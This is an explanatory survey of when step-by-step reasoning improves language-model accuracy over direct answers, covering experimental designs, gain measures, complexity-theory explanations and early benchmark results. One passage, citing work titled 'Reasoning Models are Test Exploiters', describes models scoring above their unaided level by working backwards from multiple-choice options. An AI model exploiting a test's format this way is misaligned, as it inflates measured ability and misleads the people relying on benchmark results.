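# Which tasks language models do better with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers

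## Direct answers, chains of thought and how the gain is measured

A large language model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps before answering. Writing out the steps raises accuracy greatly on some tasks, hardly at all on others, and lowers it on a few. The difference is hard to measure because experimenters have meant several things by "with reasoning" and "without reasoning".

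### Tokens, steps and reasoning models

Language models read and write text as tokens: words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. To produce one token the network runs a single forward pass. The text so far enters at the first layer, each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and starts the next pass on the longer text. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERTHINK*, write the process as

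$$p(r \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, q)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The number of layers never changes, so a longer response means more passes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote.

Take the question "What is 37 × 24?" A direct answer is "888" and nothing else. A chain of thought might run "37 × 20 = 740; 37 × 4 = 148; 740 + 148 = 888". To answer directly, the network has to get from the question to the start of the product in one forward pass. With the steps written out, no single pass has to do more than a piece of a small multiplication or an addition, because the partial products are already in the text when the sum needs them. (Theorems on serial computation make this intuition precise.)

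A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before it responds. In the notation above, the model first generates a trace $c$ from the question, often thousands of tokens long, and then generates the response $r$ from both. Many current models let the user switch the trace on or off (thinking mode and non-thinking mode) or set roughly how long it is (reasoning effort). As Kim and colleagues point out, the response in non-thinking mode can still contain a step-by-step solution, so $r$ is not necessarily a direct answer when the trace is off. This is the source of much of the confusion in the literature.

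The comparison matters for AI alignment as well as for speed and cost. Some proposals in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, would discourage neural networks from learning to search and plan internally. How much worse models would perform under such a restriction depends on which tasks need deliberation, meaning serial computation spent on one question before the model commits to an answer. Experiments with written steps give only indirect evidence about this, because a model that answers directly can still do a good deal of computation inside its layers.

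### Two prompts to one model

The oldest design gives the same model the same question under two prompts. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) used it in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* on 20 datasets and 14 models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the other told it to answer immediately. A parser then extracted the final answer from each output. The main advantage of this design is that the model's weights are identical under both prompts.

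The two prompts also differ in wording, which can change scores on its own. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried 24 prompt styles and found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, shifted by 4–5%. A three-point gain from a single pair of prompts is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps. Large gains are stronger evidence, particularly because Sprague and colleagues found only slight differences among the prompts they tried for eliciting reasoning.

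Models also don't always comply when a prompt asks for a direct answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often current models return a bare answer when told to. In five models with thinking fully disabled, a strict answer-only instruction raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, and mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Most responses still contained extra text, so full compliance would probably have lowered accuracy further. Accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable.

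Experimenters have two ways to make sure that a direct prompt gets a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues tracked where the answer appeared in the output, to check that it came early. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, told models to output a single token, such as the letter of an option. That is about as strict as a direct answer can get, but it suits only multiple-choice questions and does not work on models that always write a reasoning trace before answering.

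### One model with thinking switched on and off

Switching thinking mode on or off doesn't change the model's weights and nearly eliminates the wording problem, but the model can still write reasoning steps in its visible answer when thinking is off. Lei and colleagues found explicit inference in 99.9% of the open-ended answers that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, gave with thinking disabled. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a second model to classify the non-thinking outputs of three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba. It labelled 92–100% of them as containing reasoning.

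A training experiment from the same work shows how much this distorts the gain. Wang and colleagues trained three variants of one base model: one that always writes a trace, one that never does, and a hybrid with a switch. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, switching the hybrid from non-thinking to thinking raised accuracy from 77.42% to 86.12%, a gain of 8.7 points. Between the two single-mode variants, the gain was 33.6 points, from 53.10% to 86.66%. Accuracy with reasoning was almost the same in both comparisons, so the gains differ mainly because of the baselines. In non-thinking mode, the hybrid wrote an average of 2,971 tokens per problem, full of "wait" and "hmm", while the variant that never writes a trace averaged 430.

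On AIME24, a much harder set of 30 problems, the hybrid's non-thinking answers were short (854 tokens) and almost free of such words. The two comparisons gave much closer gains there, at 24.3 and 31.0 points. So a mode switch understates the gain most where the non-thinking answers contain reasoning steps. But even 430 tokens is far too long for a bare answer to a mathematics problem, so the 33.6 points presumably still underestimate the gain from extended reasoning over a direct answer.

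Comparisons also differ in how much computation each method uses. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) took a reasoning model with no switch for turning its reasoning off and filled in its trace with one sentence declaring the thinking finished, so that the model went straight to a worked solution. It then used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. On most of their benchmarks it was less accurate on single attempts, but on two sets of formal proofs it did about as well as with the full trace. When they held both versions to the same small token budget, the version without a trace did better. At 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, it scored 51.3 and the version with a trace scored 28.9. I would not infer much about the value of reasoning from those two scores, since a 700-token budget cuts off many traces before they reach an answer. At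 around 3,500 tokens, the version with a trace was ahead again on single attempts.

Whether the extra computation in step-by-step reasoning counts as a confound depends on the question. Sprague and colleagues hold that a truly fair comparison would match it, for instance by pooling the answers to several direct prompts. That is the right comparison for someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation. But if the question is how much worse a model does when it can't reason step by step, the extra serial computation is what is being studied, and the useful control is the same amount of computation run in parallel.

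### A reasoning model against its non-reasoning counterpart

The remaining design compares two models, one trained to reason at length and one not. Unlike turning one model's thinking on and off, this comparison captures how the training changed the weights. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison, since Claude with thinking off is not the base model from which Anthropic built it. But two models seldom differ only in reasoning training. They may also differ in size, data, age and anything else their developers changed between releases.

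Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, first compared different models, and the results suggested that reasoning made emotional-support conversations worse. When they switched thinking on and off within 11 models, they found no significant decrease in any model's scores (the pooled change was +0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero) and withdrew the claim. The work is a company preprint and other language models did the scoring, so the null result is limited evidence about emotional support. But it is a convincing warning about measuring the effect of reasoning by comparing different models.

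The way models are labelled also makes the gain harder to measure. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and sorted them by whether they emit a separate stream of reasoning tokens, but it notes that a model without one may still reason in its visible answer.

The cleanest version of this design trains both models specifically for the comparison. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained pairs of smaller student models on the two sets of outputs, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter student with reasoning scored 55.4, while the 14-billion-parameter student without it scored 53.6. At the smallest size, reasoning lowered scores on general multiple-choice questions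 by 6.1 points. For the same amount of computation, a larger student without reasoning was usually the better choice, with exceptions on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above.

Some studies use several designs at once. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 scored about 5 points higher in its thinking variant, that GPT-5 improved steadily but by diminishing amounts as its thinking budget grew, and that Llama 3.1 fell from 30.02% to 27.38% under a step-by-step prompt. On a second test set, Llama 3.1 rose from 12.80% to 36.29% with reasoning. Any single answer to whether reasoning helps at this task would have to combine results from different models and interventions, including both gains and a loss.

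### The gain and the share of errors removed

Write $A_d$ for accuracy without reasoning and $A_r$ for accuracy with it. The gain is the plain difference, in percentage points:

$$A_r - A_d$$

The share of errors removed divides the gain by the error rate without reasoning:

$$\frac{A_r - A_d}{1 - A_d}$$

The two can put the same tasks in a different order, as three invented tasks show.

| Invented task | $A_d$ | $A_r$ | Gain | Share of errors removed |
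|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating puzzles | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| Olympiad problems | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 16% |
| Unit conversions | 90% | 98% | 8 points | 80% |

Unit conversions have the smallest gain but by far the largest share of errors removed. The gain counts extra correct answers per hundred questions, which matters most if each correct answer has the same value. The share of errors removed is more informative when errors have serious consequences. For example, without step-by-step reasoning, the error rate on unit conversions would rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

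In the 14-billion-parameter student models trained by Boizard and colleagues, reasoning added 8.1 points on both general open-ended and general multiple-choice questions. That gain eliminated 24% of the errors on the open-ended questions and 46% on the multiple-choice questions. The second share is larger because the multiple-choice scores started higher, leaving fewer errors to eliminate.

The share is undefined when $A_d$ is 100%, and it magnifies losses when $A_d$ is high. A fall from 90% to 85%, for example, is a gain of −5 points but a share of −50%. Both measures are also net figures, so they don't show how many items the model got right directly but wrong with reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, gives the breakdown for its reasoning category. Both modes were right on 79.85% of items, only thinking mode on 16.58%,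 and only non-thinking mode on 1.72%. That is a gain of 14.9 points and a share of about 81%.

### Ceilings and guessing

When a model already scores 97% without reasoning, no method can add more than three percentage points. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, found essentially identical results for Gemma4-31B with thinking on and off across four tasks where the model already scored near the maximum. The paper suggests that the reasoning trace adds no information relevant to the decision. That may be right, but the ceiling on scores alone would produce the same result, and only harder versions of the tasks could distinguish the two explanations.

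The ceiling is often below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. Expert reviewers for Wang and colleagues found 350 incorrect answers and 385 unusable questions in the material they took from MMLU. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong and reasoning raises a model's score from 90% to 94%, the model has removed 40% of its measured errors but 80% of those it could have removed. Chain of thought had lowered scores on MMLU, but it raised GPT-4o's score by 19% on the harder MMLU-Pro. The ceiling accounts for only part of this change, because MMLU-Pro also has up to ten options per question instead of four, fewer easy questions and more that require calculation.

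Guessing compresses gains from the other end. If a model truly solves a fraction $s$ of the questions and picks at random among $k$ options on the rest, its measured accuracy is

$$A = s + \frac{1 - s}{k}$$

and every true gain shrinks by the factor $1 - 1/k$. Let reasoning raise $s$ from 40% to 60%. With ten options the measured gain is 18 points, with four it is 15, and on yes/no questions it is 10. The share of errors removed stays at one third throughout, since the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels. This is a real advantage when comparing tests with different formats, though it holds only for blind guessing, and a model that can rule out two options of four is not guessing blindly.

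Visible options can also inflate a gain. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options in view, and measured the excess as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy when the model reasons with the options in front of it and $A_{FT}$ is accuracy when it must produce the answer unaided. $E$ is zero when the options help only through blind guessing. A model that solves 60% of questions unaided should reach 70% with four options; if it reaches 80%, $E$ is 10 points. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text level, because they drew on information in the options themselves. Part of a gain on a multiple-choice test can therefore come from working backwards from the candidates, a skill of little use when nobody supplies any.

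## Why writing steps out can add computing power

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose fixed number of layers limits what one forward pass can compute. A longer question gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. Within one forward pass, a result from the top layer cannot be fed back into the bottom layer.

Writing a result down as a token lets the next pass build on it with all of the layers again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the model's effective depth in proportion to the number of tokens written. Filler tokens don't have this effect, because their content is fixed in advance and carries no result forward.

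### TC0 and inherently serial problems

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a string of bits into an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures how much of that work has to happen in sequence.

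TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some can be majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting easy. For example, adding up a long list of whole numbers is in TC0. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems a very large team could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input.

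Here, a problem is inherently serial if no such family of circuits solves it on every input. Proofs that a particular problem is inherently serial usually assume a conjecture, most often that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that can grow with the logarithm of $n$. Most complexity theorists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

Earlier work placed transformers that answer directly inside TC0, assuming a fixed number of layers and on the order of $\log n$ bits per internal number. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes as the model writes more steps.

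| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can do (a device with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time) |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

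The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised network in which each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, no position attends to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of its internal state, a slight generalisation of standard practice. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation in practice.

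Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion more concretely in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proving that a transformer writing $T$ tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. For each gate, the model uses attention to look up the inputs, computes the output and writes it as a token that later gates can use. The proof allows different weights for each input length. They also showed why a very short chain adds little. If the model writes only about $\log n$ tokens, the number of possible chains is polynomial in $n$, so a wide, shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. To solve problems outside TC0, the model needs a chain whose length grows much faster than $\log n$.

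Feng and colleagues applied the same tools to two kinds of school mathematics: arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime to keep the numbers small. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, no transformer within those limits can directly answer every case once the problems are large enough. But a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out the arithmetic solutions step by step, and four layers are enough for the equations. Answering directly is hard because so little of the calculation can run in parallel, even though the total amount is modest.

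Experiments supported this. Three-layer transformers trained on worked solutions had almost perfect accuracy, while models trained to give only the answer mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. The same pattern held for edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another. The usual method fills in a table in which each cell depends on neighbouring cells, and a chain of thought can write the cells in order.

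### Composing permutations

Five numbered cards lie in a row in the order 1 2 3 4 5. An instruction lists five places in the current row, and the new row takes its cards from those places in the order listed. The instruction 3 4 1 2 5 moves the card in third place to first, the one in fourth place to second, and so on. The task is to give the final row after a sequence of instructions. A model that reasons step by step writes the row after each instruction.

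| Instruction | Row the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2 1 3 5 4 | 2 1 3 5 4 |
| 3 4 1 2 5 | 3 5 2 1 4 |
| 1 5 2 4 3 | 3 4 5 1 2 |
| 4 3 5 1 2 | 1 5 2 3 4 |

The model needs only the previous row and the next instruction to write each row, so the hundredth step is no harder than the second. A model that answers directly has to produce 1 5 2 3 4 without writing any of the earlier rows.

Given four instructions, one part of the network could merge the first two into a single instruction while another part merges the last two, and a later layer could combine the results. That takes two rounds instead of four, and 1,024 instructions would take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the sequence, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. A shortcut that always needs the same number of rounds almost certainly doesn't exist. David Barrington proved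 in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so such a shortcut would make TC0 and NC1 equal.

Adding a sequence of numbers modulo 7 is in TC0. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a shallow circuit can add them all at once, although a model can also work step by step and write a running total after each number.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both tasks. On permutations, models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing one number out of five, while models with a chain solved the task. Worked solutions also give a model more to learn from. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained another group with the correct running result as a label at every input position, but didn't let those models write the results down and reuse them. These models also failed on permutations, so richer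 training labels can't explain the difference. On addition modulo 7, shallow models trained this way did well on sequences of moderate length. A chain still helped, especially on long sequences, so steps can be useful in practice even when the theory doesn't require them.

Under the expressivity account, gains should be largest on tasks that require a long sequence of operations, each depending on the result of the one before, such as tracking a changing state, evaluating nested expressions, or running a program by hand. This fits the finding by Sprague and colleagues that most of the benefit comes from executing steps. The account gives no reason to expect a gain on questions that need only one or two operations.

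### Steps that connect what training kept apart

Writing out steps can help a model combine facts that rarely appear together in its training text. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and the page on Paris describes its climate, but pages on countries seldom describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on such text learns both facts well but has little direct evidence connecting France to its capital's climate. If it writes "the capital of France is Paris" first, it can use each fact in turn. This benefit is unrelated to network depth, since the question needs only two lookups, far fewer than a large network has layers for.

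In general, if $B$ carries all the information that $A$ provides about $C$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

and a model can estimate the left side from the two factors on the right without ever having seen $A$ and $C$ together. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this reduces bias in a simple case: an ideal learner sees only neighbouring pairs from a chain of variables, and a penalty pulls its predictions toward uniform guessing wherever it has no data. Asked directly about two distant variables, the learner guesses uniformly. Reasoning through the variables between them gives a mixture of the truth and that guess. If the true probability of a yes is 0.9 and the mixture puts 80% of its weight on the truth, the estimate is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for the direct answer.

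They then trained transformers on artificial networks of 100 linked variables, showing only some of the variables in each sample. They tested the models on pairs that never appeared together, choosing strongly linked pairs because a model can do nearly as well by ignoring a weak link. Intermediate steps helped only when each sample came from one neighbourhood of the network. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models given the ideal ones. Step-by-step reasoning should therefore help with questions that combine facts from separate documents, provided the model knows each fact. It should help very little when a single document answers the question.

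Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* that a prompt often doesn't make clear which task the model should perform, and that worked examples show it how to break an unfamiliar problem into sub-tasks it mastered in pretraining. They object that Feng and colleagues' depth explanation neglects this uncertainty. The objection is fair for general-purpose models, but uncertainty about the task can't explain the permutation results, because those transformers had only one task to learn. If Jiao and colleagues are right, step-by-step reasoning should help most with new combinations of familiar operations.

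### Repeated rules and smaller choices

Writing out steps may also help more when the steps are similar. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) models a solution as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the previous one and on the rule for that step. The language model has to work out the rules from examples in its prompt. An example without reasoning shows only the start and the end, while a worked example with $T$ steps shows every transition. If all the steps follow the same rule, each worked example gives $T$ observations of it, and the number of examples needed falls roughly as $1/T$. If each step follows a different rule, the observations can't be pooled, and this reduction disappears.

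The steps help more when the rule is noisy. Suppose the rule keeps a two-state system in its current state with probability 0.8. The gap in probability between the likelier and the less likely outcome is 0.6 after one step, but only $0.6^3 = 0.216$ after three. The number of observations needed to identify the likelier outcome grows with the inverse square of this gap, so identifying it after three steps takes almost eight times as many observations as after one.

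On this account, writing out steps should help more with long calculations that repeat one operation than with questions that need a different kind of inference at each stage. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic tests, steps did help more when the rules were identical, though they also helped when the rules differed. The theory assumes a model that counts the transitions in its examples and picks the most frequent, so it explains less about prompts without examples, which are the kind people give most reasoning models.

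Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, start from the number of possible answers. They derive a bound on the error of a classifier that grows as

$$m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible answers, $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many dimensions the inputs really vary in. A chain of thought replaces one choice among $N$ answers with a series of choices among fewer options. Each choice adds its own error, but the errors can still sum to less than the error of the single large choice.

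If $d = 4$, error grows with the square root of the number of options. Leaving out the factor that depends on $D$, the error is 100 for one choice among 10,000 answers, 20 in total for two choices among 100, and about 12.6 for four choices among 10. Splitting further, into yes/no choices, raises the total to about 19. With only four possible answers, one direct choice has an error of 2 and two yes/no choices have a total of 2.8, so splitting increases the error. Step-by-step reasoning should therefore improve accuracy greatly when there are many possible answers and lower it when there are few, and there should be a best number of steps.

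The evidence that language models behave this way is still indirect. When Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B human-written solutions to school word problems, its predictions of each next token were much more certain than when it had to state the answer at once. This result fits the theory, but it also fits the other explanations.

The accounts conflict on a yes/no version of the permutation task, which asks whether a long sequence of instructions returns the cards to their original order. On Nadgir and colleagues' account, a model should answer directly because there are only two possible answers. But the expressivity theorems imply that a direct answer will fail on some long sequences. The conflict probably arises because the error formula assumes that inputs with the same answer lie close together. When Nadgir and colleagues broke this assumption by grouping images at random, error no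 longer followed the formula. Permutation sequences with the same answer are presumably scattered similarly. The number of answer options listed with a question is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning will help.

### How much fits in one pass

The expressivity theorems are worst-case results. A problem is outside TC0 if every shallow circuit fails on some inputs, however rare. A benchmark has questions of limited length, and a model could in principle answer nearly all of them directly even if the general problem is inherently serial. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's ceiling as the highest average accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. The ceiling is close to 100% for some inherently serial tasks, but for others it falls to the level of guessing as the inputs grow longer. The paper uses an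 earlier theorem to show that the second group includes composing random permutations from A5, a set of 60 of the 120 ways to arrange five objects.

They trained small transformers on this task, supplying the correct running result at every position, then measured how many steps each network could track correctly in a single pass. Two-layer networks managed about 8 steps, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. So a fixed-depth network can carry out many steps without writing anything, and more than one step per layer. However, these networks were trained only on this task, and a general-purpose model gets no such practice.

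Qwen3-32B did far worse when given the same task as a written puzzle about rotating an object. With its full chain of thought, it got 62% right on sequences of four rotations and 29% on eight. Without a chain, it scored no more than 3% at any length, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. He et al. present this as agreement with their theorems, but limited depth is an unlikely cause of failure at four rotations, because a trained eight-layer network can track more than a hundred steps. Qwen3-32B also scored no better than chance on a version of the puzzle equivalent to addition modulo 60, which a shallow circuit can solve at any length. A more plausible explanation is that its training never taught it to do these calculations in one pass.

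Their results on mathematics benchmarks are open to the same doubt. He and colleagues let four reasoning models finish their chains on MATH500, then replaced the chains with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. On AIME24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. But nobody knows how high a model could score on either benchmark without written reasoning. Some of the problems the models then missed may need more serial computation than one pass can provide. Others may need only a calculation that the model has learned to do in writing but could, with more training, do within its layers.

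## Word problems and BIG-Bench Hard, where the first gains were found

Experimenters found that language models do better when they write out steps, and theorists explained why later. The first clear gains came on arithmetic and on tracing a program's execution, where the right steps are easy to specify.

### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text showed 9 + 7, with the 6 recorded and the 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and then the answer, 86. They trained other models on the same sums without the intermediate steps, and all the training sums used numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved sums of this length, and on nine- and ten-digit numbers they improved steadily with size. The models without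 a scratchpad failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size tested.

Richer training text doesn't fully explain the gain, as was also the case in Li and colleagues' permutation experiments. When the researchers further trained scratchpad models to answer directly, the models did no better than those that had never been trained with a scratchpad.

Predicting the output of Python programs was harder. A model with 137 billion parameters learned either to give the output directly or to first write a scratchpad listing the value of every variable after each line. After training on 374 programming tasks, it solved 10.3% of test tasks directly and 5.1% with the scratchpad. With about 17,000 more training programs, it solved 17.3% with the scratchpad and 5.1% directly, and still more data raised the scratchpad result to 26.6%. A model that hasn't learned to write correct steps can do worse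 with them than without them.

### GSM8K and the first prompts

Most early work on step-by-step reasoning used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, a woman bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8 dozen, multiplying by 12 gives 96 cookies, and dividing by 16 gives 6 each. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final number.

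*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported larger gains without any training. It compared a prompt containing eight example questions with short worked solutions to one containing the same questions with only the answers. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used no examples. It added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. In the table, MultiArith is an older set of multi-step word problems, PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and text-davinci-002 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

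| Method | Model | GSM8K, direct → with steps | MultiArith, direct → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on solutions (Cobbe and colleagues) | GPT-3 6B | 5.2% → 20.6% | not reported |
| Eight worked examples (Wei and colleagues) | PaLM 540B | 17.9% → 56.9% | 42.2% → 94.7% |
| Eight worked examples (Wei and colleagues) | text-davinci-002 | 15.6% → 46.9% | 33.8% → 91.7% |
| One added sentence (Kojima and colleagues) | PaLM 540B | 12.5% → 43.0% | 25.5% → 66.1% |
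| One added sentence (Kojima and colleagues) | text-davinci-002 | 10.4% → 40.7% | 17.7% → 78.7% |

Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gain, using LaMDA, a weaker Google model whose GSM8K score rose from 6.5% to 14.3% with a chain of thought. To test whether the model only needed more tokens to compute with, they had it write a row of dots as long as the required equation, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the worked examples only helped it draw on relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, though it did raise accuracy on easier problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows almost directly from the wording. So the model had to write out the steps in a useful form before giving its answer.

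In the same papers, step-by-step reasoning helped little on some tasks. On word problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% under both prompts, which leaves little room for a gain. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had more room, but PaLM's score rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%, and text-davinci-002's fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. With only the single added sentence, text-davinci-002's score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues read the model's reasoning in that test and found much of it reasonable. For example, when asked what someone needs for getting in shape, the model discussed exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three of the five options when the test allowed one.

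Some of the early gains are artefacts of how the researchers extracted answers. On StrategyQA, which asks yes/no questions that need several facts, Kojima and colleagues report a rise from 12.7% with direct answers to 54.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so 12.7% can't be a fair measure of the model's ability. When they ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the direct score was 54.3% and the step-by-step score 52.3%, so the 42-point gain became a 2-point loss. On a task of tracking whether a coin is still heads up after four possible flips, the same change raised the direct score from 12.8% to 53.8%, but the model reached 87.8% with steps, a gain of 34 points. The change made little difference to scores on GSM8K or MultiArith.

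The wording of the prompt affected scores much more in the early models than in the later ones that Sprague and colleagues tested. On MultiArith, scores ranged from 45.7% to 78.7% across nine phrases that encouraged reasoning. The score with "Don't think. Just feel." was 18.8%, about the same as with no added phrase.

### Why only large models seemed to benefit

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. They called it an emergent ability, meaning that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 4.9% to 4.1%, and that of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4%. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Direct accuracy rose only slowly with size, so the benefit of step-by-step reasoning seemed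 to appear suddenly.

Their own results suggest a less definite threshold. With step-by-step reasoning, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on the easier MultiArith problems, and from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters had also improved in the experiments with scratchpads and written GSM8K solutions, once they were trained on the steps.

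A gradual improvement in a model's accuracy on single steps could look like a sudden improvement on whole problems. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 50% per step it solves 6% of problems, at 80% it solves 41%, and at 95% it solves 81%. A model therefore has to be fairly reliable at single steps before reasoning through several of them helps much.

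The models' errors fit this account. On a problem about how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest version converted the wire's length to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. Most of the smaller model's mistakes were like this one or came from leaving out a step. Faulty arithmetic mattered less, since applying a calculator to the equations in the largest model's reasoning chains raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

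Parameter count was therefore an indirect measure of how well a model could do the individual steps, and it became a poor measure once training improved. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, has as many parameters as the PaLM model that lost accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, yet reasoning in steps raises its GSM8K score by 76 points.

### Twenty-five tasks on two small models

That result comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They measured direct and step-by-step accuracy on 25 tasks as baselines for an experiment on rotating a model's hidden states. The tasks were GSM8K, StrategyQA and most of BIG-Bench Hard, which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues drew from BIG-bench, a much larger set of tests for language models. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, or 27 if each size of a puzzle counts separately, as it does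 in this paper. Mehrafarin and Konstas left out four, three because they could not extract answers reliably in the hidden-state experiment and one because the models often wrote no reasoning steps.

The models were LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, the two prompts differed only in the system instruction, which either asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to give the answer without showing steps. The direct prompt produced about one token per question, so the models did answer without writing out steps. The reasoning chains averaged 197 tokens on LLaMA and 245 on Qwen.

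| Task | What the model must do | LLaMA 3.1 8B, direct → with steps | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve a school word problem | 9% → 85% | 20% → 90% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Evaluate a nested expression | 0% → 66% | 2% → 89% |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | Say who holds what after a series of swaps | 16% → 58% | 19% → 84% |
| Web of Lies | Work out whether someone tells the truth from a chain of claims | 51% → 92% | 58% → 95% |
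| Date Understanding | Infer a date from a short description | 47% → 72% | 57% → 75% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | Work out an order from clues | 30% → 42% | 50% → 52% |
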